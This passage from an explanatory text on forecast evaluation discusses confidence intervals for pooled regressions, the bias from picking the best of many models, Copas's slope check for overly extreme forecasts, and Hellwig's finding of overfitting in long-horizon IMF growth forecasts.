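In *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025) derive such an interval for one comparison, between a pooled regression and separate regressions for each unit. The pooled regression's error minus the separate regressions' error is approximately the squared bias from pooling minus the variance of the separate fits.

The spread of the separately estimated coefficients includes their estimation error, so it estimates the squared bias plus the variance. Subtracting the estimated variance twice gives an estimate of the squared bias minus the variance, which is the quantity the forecaster wants. Kutta and colleagues prove that the interval is reliable when there are many units and long records, even if the errors are correlated across units and over time.

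They tested it in simulations with five predictors. The table gives how often a 95 percent interval contained the true difference when each unit also had its own intercept:

| Periods | Same coefficients, 100 units | Same coefficients, 500 units | Different coefficients, 100 units | Different coefficients, 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 36% | 89% | 63% |
| 15 | 98% | 78% | 95% | 90% |
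| 20 | 99% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| 30 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% |

With ten periods, adding units makes the interval less reliable. The interval narrows around the wrong value because the errors in estimating the noise from short records do not average out. The interval was reliable even with ten periods when there were no separate intercepts and the errors were independent. The smallest simulated panel had 100 units, so these results don't show how the method would work with 12 regions.

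### The best of many models

Choosing among models on the test data makes the winner look better than it is, just as choosing among settings does. Suppose a forecaster tests ten models on the 12 regions, and each is only as good as the baseline. Each model has a 7.3 percent chance of beating the baseline in at least nine regions. If the models' results are independent, the chance that at least one model does this is 1 − 0.927¹⁰, or 53 percent.

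Choosing the best of several models also tends to overestimate its gain. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results with the same true value is on average 1.54 standard errors above that value. With 12 regions and five test years, the standard error in the earlier example was 0.39, so the best of ten worthless models would show an average gain of about 0.6. Models tested on the same outcomes usually have correlated results, which reduces the overestimate. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the average gain would be about 0.4.

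Varoquaux showed this with brain scans of a person looking at pictures of faces and places. Swapping the labels in every second session left nothing to predict, so the true accuracy was 50 percent. Varoquaux ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, their scores ranged from 44 to 52 percent. The highest score was 57 percent with six sessions and 71 percent with four.

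Selection of this kind may affect whole fields. Varoquaux compared published brain-imaging studies and found that those with fewer cases typically reported higher accuracy. One explanation is that accuracy estimates from small studies vary more and researchers mostly publish the high ones. Another is that larger studies include more varied patients, who are harder to classify.

The most reliable remedy is to choose the model in the inner loop of the rolling test, where the settings are also chosen. If there are too few data for that, the forecaster can make the test stricter by dividing the 0.05 limit by the number of models compared. With ten models the limit becomes 0.005, so the best model would have to win in at least 11 of the 12 regions.

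This rule is too strict when the models' results are closely correlated. Resampling can account for the correlation. If a model is no better than the baseline, swapping their errors in any region should make no difference. The forecaster can therefore choose a set of regions, reverse the sign of every model's gain in those regions, and record the best model's average gain across all regions. Repeating this for all 4,096 possible sets shows how large the best gain would be by luck. This still treats the regions as independent. With any remedy, the forecaster must also count every model tried, including the abandoned ones.

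### Copas's check for forecasts that are too extreme

A comparison with a baseline doesn't show what is wrong with a model. A check by the statistician John Copas (1983) can reveal one common fault, which is that the forecasts vary too much. The forecaster regresses the outcomes on the forecasts:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + error

If *b* is 1, the forecasts vary by the right amount. If *b* is below 1, they are too extreme, so high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. If *b* is above 1, they are too cautious. The corrected forecast is *a* + *b* × forecast, which pulls forecasts towards the average outcome when *b* is between 0 and 1. For example, if *b* is 0.5 and the average forecast and average growth rate are both 4 percent, a forecast of 8 percent is corrected to 6 percent.

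The check has to use outcomes the model was not fitted to, because a least-squares model always has a slope of exactly 1 on its own training data, however much it overfits.

Overfitting lowers the slope because an overfitted forecast contains noise from the training data, which makes it vary more without making it follow new outcomes any better. The slope is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes divided by the variance of the forecasts. If a model's coefficients are right on average, this equals

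signal / (signal + variance)

The signal is the part of the outcome's variance that the model would explain with perfect coefficients, and the variance is the one from the bias-variance split. The table applies this formula to the ten-predictor example:

| Model | Training cases | Slope | Out-of-sample error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictors | 20 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
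| Ten predictors | 20 | 0.31 | 2.11 | 1.35 |
| Ten predictors | 50 | 0.66 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Ten predictors | 200 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

With 20 cases, the correction makes the ten-predictor model better than using no predictors (1.50) but worse than the two-predictor model. The slope rises towards 1 as the training data grow, and Copas proved that it falls as the number of predictors increases.

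The table assumes that the forecaster knows the slope, but a short record gives only a rough estimate. For the ten-predictor model trained on 50 cases, a slope estimated from 12 independent test cases would have a standard error of about 0.36. An estimate of 0.66 would therefore be consistent with anything from almost no signal to no overfitting.

With panel data, the forecaster should subtract the baseline from both the outcomes and the forecasts before running the regression, because differences between regions can hide the fault. Suppose a model adds worthless yearly adjustments, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, to each region's own average. Across the 12 regions, the slope would be about 0.92, which looks good only because the model gets the regions' levels right. After subtracting the baseline, the slope would be zero.

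### The IMF's growth forecasts

Hellwig (2018), in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*, applied Copas's check to economic growth forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had published since 1990. IMF economists base these forecasts largely on judgement rather than a fitted model. Hellwig argues that judgement can overfit too, because a forecaster builds a complicated picture of an economy from limited experience. Someone who knew 40 years of history for 190 countries would have 7,600 observations, but only 1,520 separate five-year periods and 40 observations of any global variable.

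Hellwig first simulated an outcome that depended on 49 predictors and fitted 50 models, ranging from one with no predictors to one with all 49. With a large training sample, the full model forecast best and its slope was close to 1. With a small sample, the full model forecast worse than the model with no predictors, and its forecasts had to be shrunk by half.

The IMF's forecasts showed little sign of overfitting at short horizons, but more as the horizon grew. For low-income countries, five-year-ahead forecasts had to be shrunk towards the average by almost 50 percent. For advanced economies, Hellwig found no systematic overfitting in forecasts of annual growth, but some in forecasts of total growth over five years.

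Three comparisons with other forecasts support the finding for low-income countries:

- *A constant.* Hellwig forecast the same growth rate for every country, the average across all countries since 1970. The IMF was much more accurate at short horizons. At five years, the constant was slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.
- *The IMF's own forecasts after correction.* Hellwig estimated the slope each year from earlier data only. The correction improved accuracy on average, mainly for low-income countries. It made forecasts slightly worse for advanced and emerging economies, so their slopes had probably changed over time.
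- *A small statistical model.* This was a penalised regression on eight variables, such as past growth and the real exchange rate (a measure of a country's prices relative to others'). It forecast more accurately than the IMF at all but the shortest horizons, and the difference was statistically significant at five years. Low-income countries accounted for the improvement.

The confidence intervals around the slopes are probably too narrow, because the standard errors do not appear to allow for shocks shared by all countries in a year. Hellwig's tests against the constant and the small model do allow for them. However, Hellwig left out annual forecasts that missed by more than 10 percentage points, which probably moved the slopes closer to 1 and made the problem look smaller.

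#### Is it overfitting?

A slope below 1 shows that forecasts are too extreme but not why. Optimism alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would lower the slope only if it were greater for countries with high forecasts. If every forecast were one point too high, the intercept *a* would be −1 and the slope would still be 1. Optimism could vary in this way because IMF forecasts assume that governments will carry out certain policies, including those agreed under IMF loan programmes. IMF economists also forecast the most likely outcome, which is higher than the average where rare crises pull the average down. This gap may be larger in more volatile economies.

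A stronger rival explanation is that forecasters neglect mean reversion. Unusually fast or slow growth tends to return towards its average, so forecasters who extrapolate recent growth too far make forecasts that are too extreme. Hellwig found that, judged against actual growth, the IMF's forecasts gave too much weight to the previous year's growth and too little to the real exchange rate. A related explanation is that forecasters overreact to news, and Hellwig cites evidence that private-sector forecasters do.

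Hellwig's case for overfitting is that the slope was lowest where experience is scarcest, at long horizons and in low-income countries. But mean reversion also matters more at long horizons, and growth is more volatile in poorer countries. For advanced economies, the IMF also has model-based forecasts and many competing forecasts to compare with its own. Errors caused by noise peculiar to each country's history should not follow a common pattern, yet the IMF overweighted recent growth across many countries. This suggests a shared habit at least as much as overfitting.

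The correction is the same in either case, provided the slope is stable. The cause still matters for what to do next, because more years of data would reduce overfitting but would not correct a tendency to extend recent growth too far.
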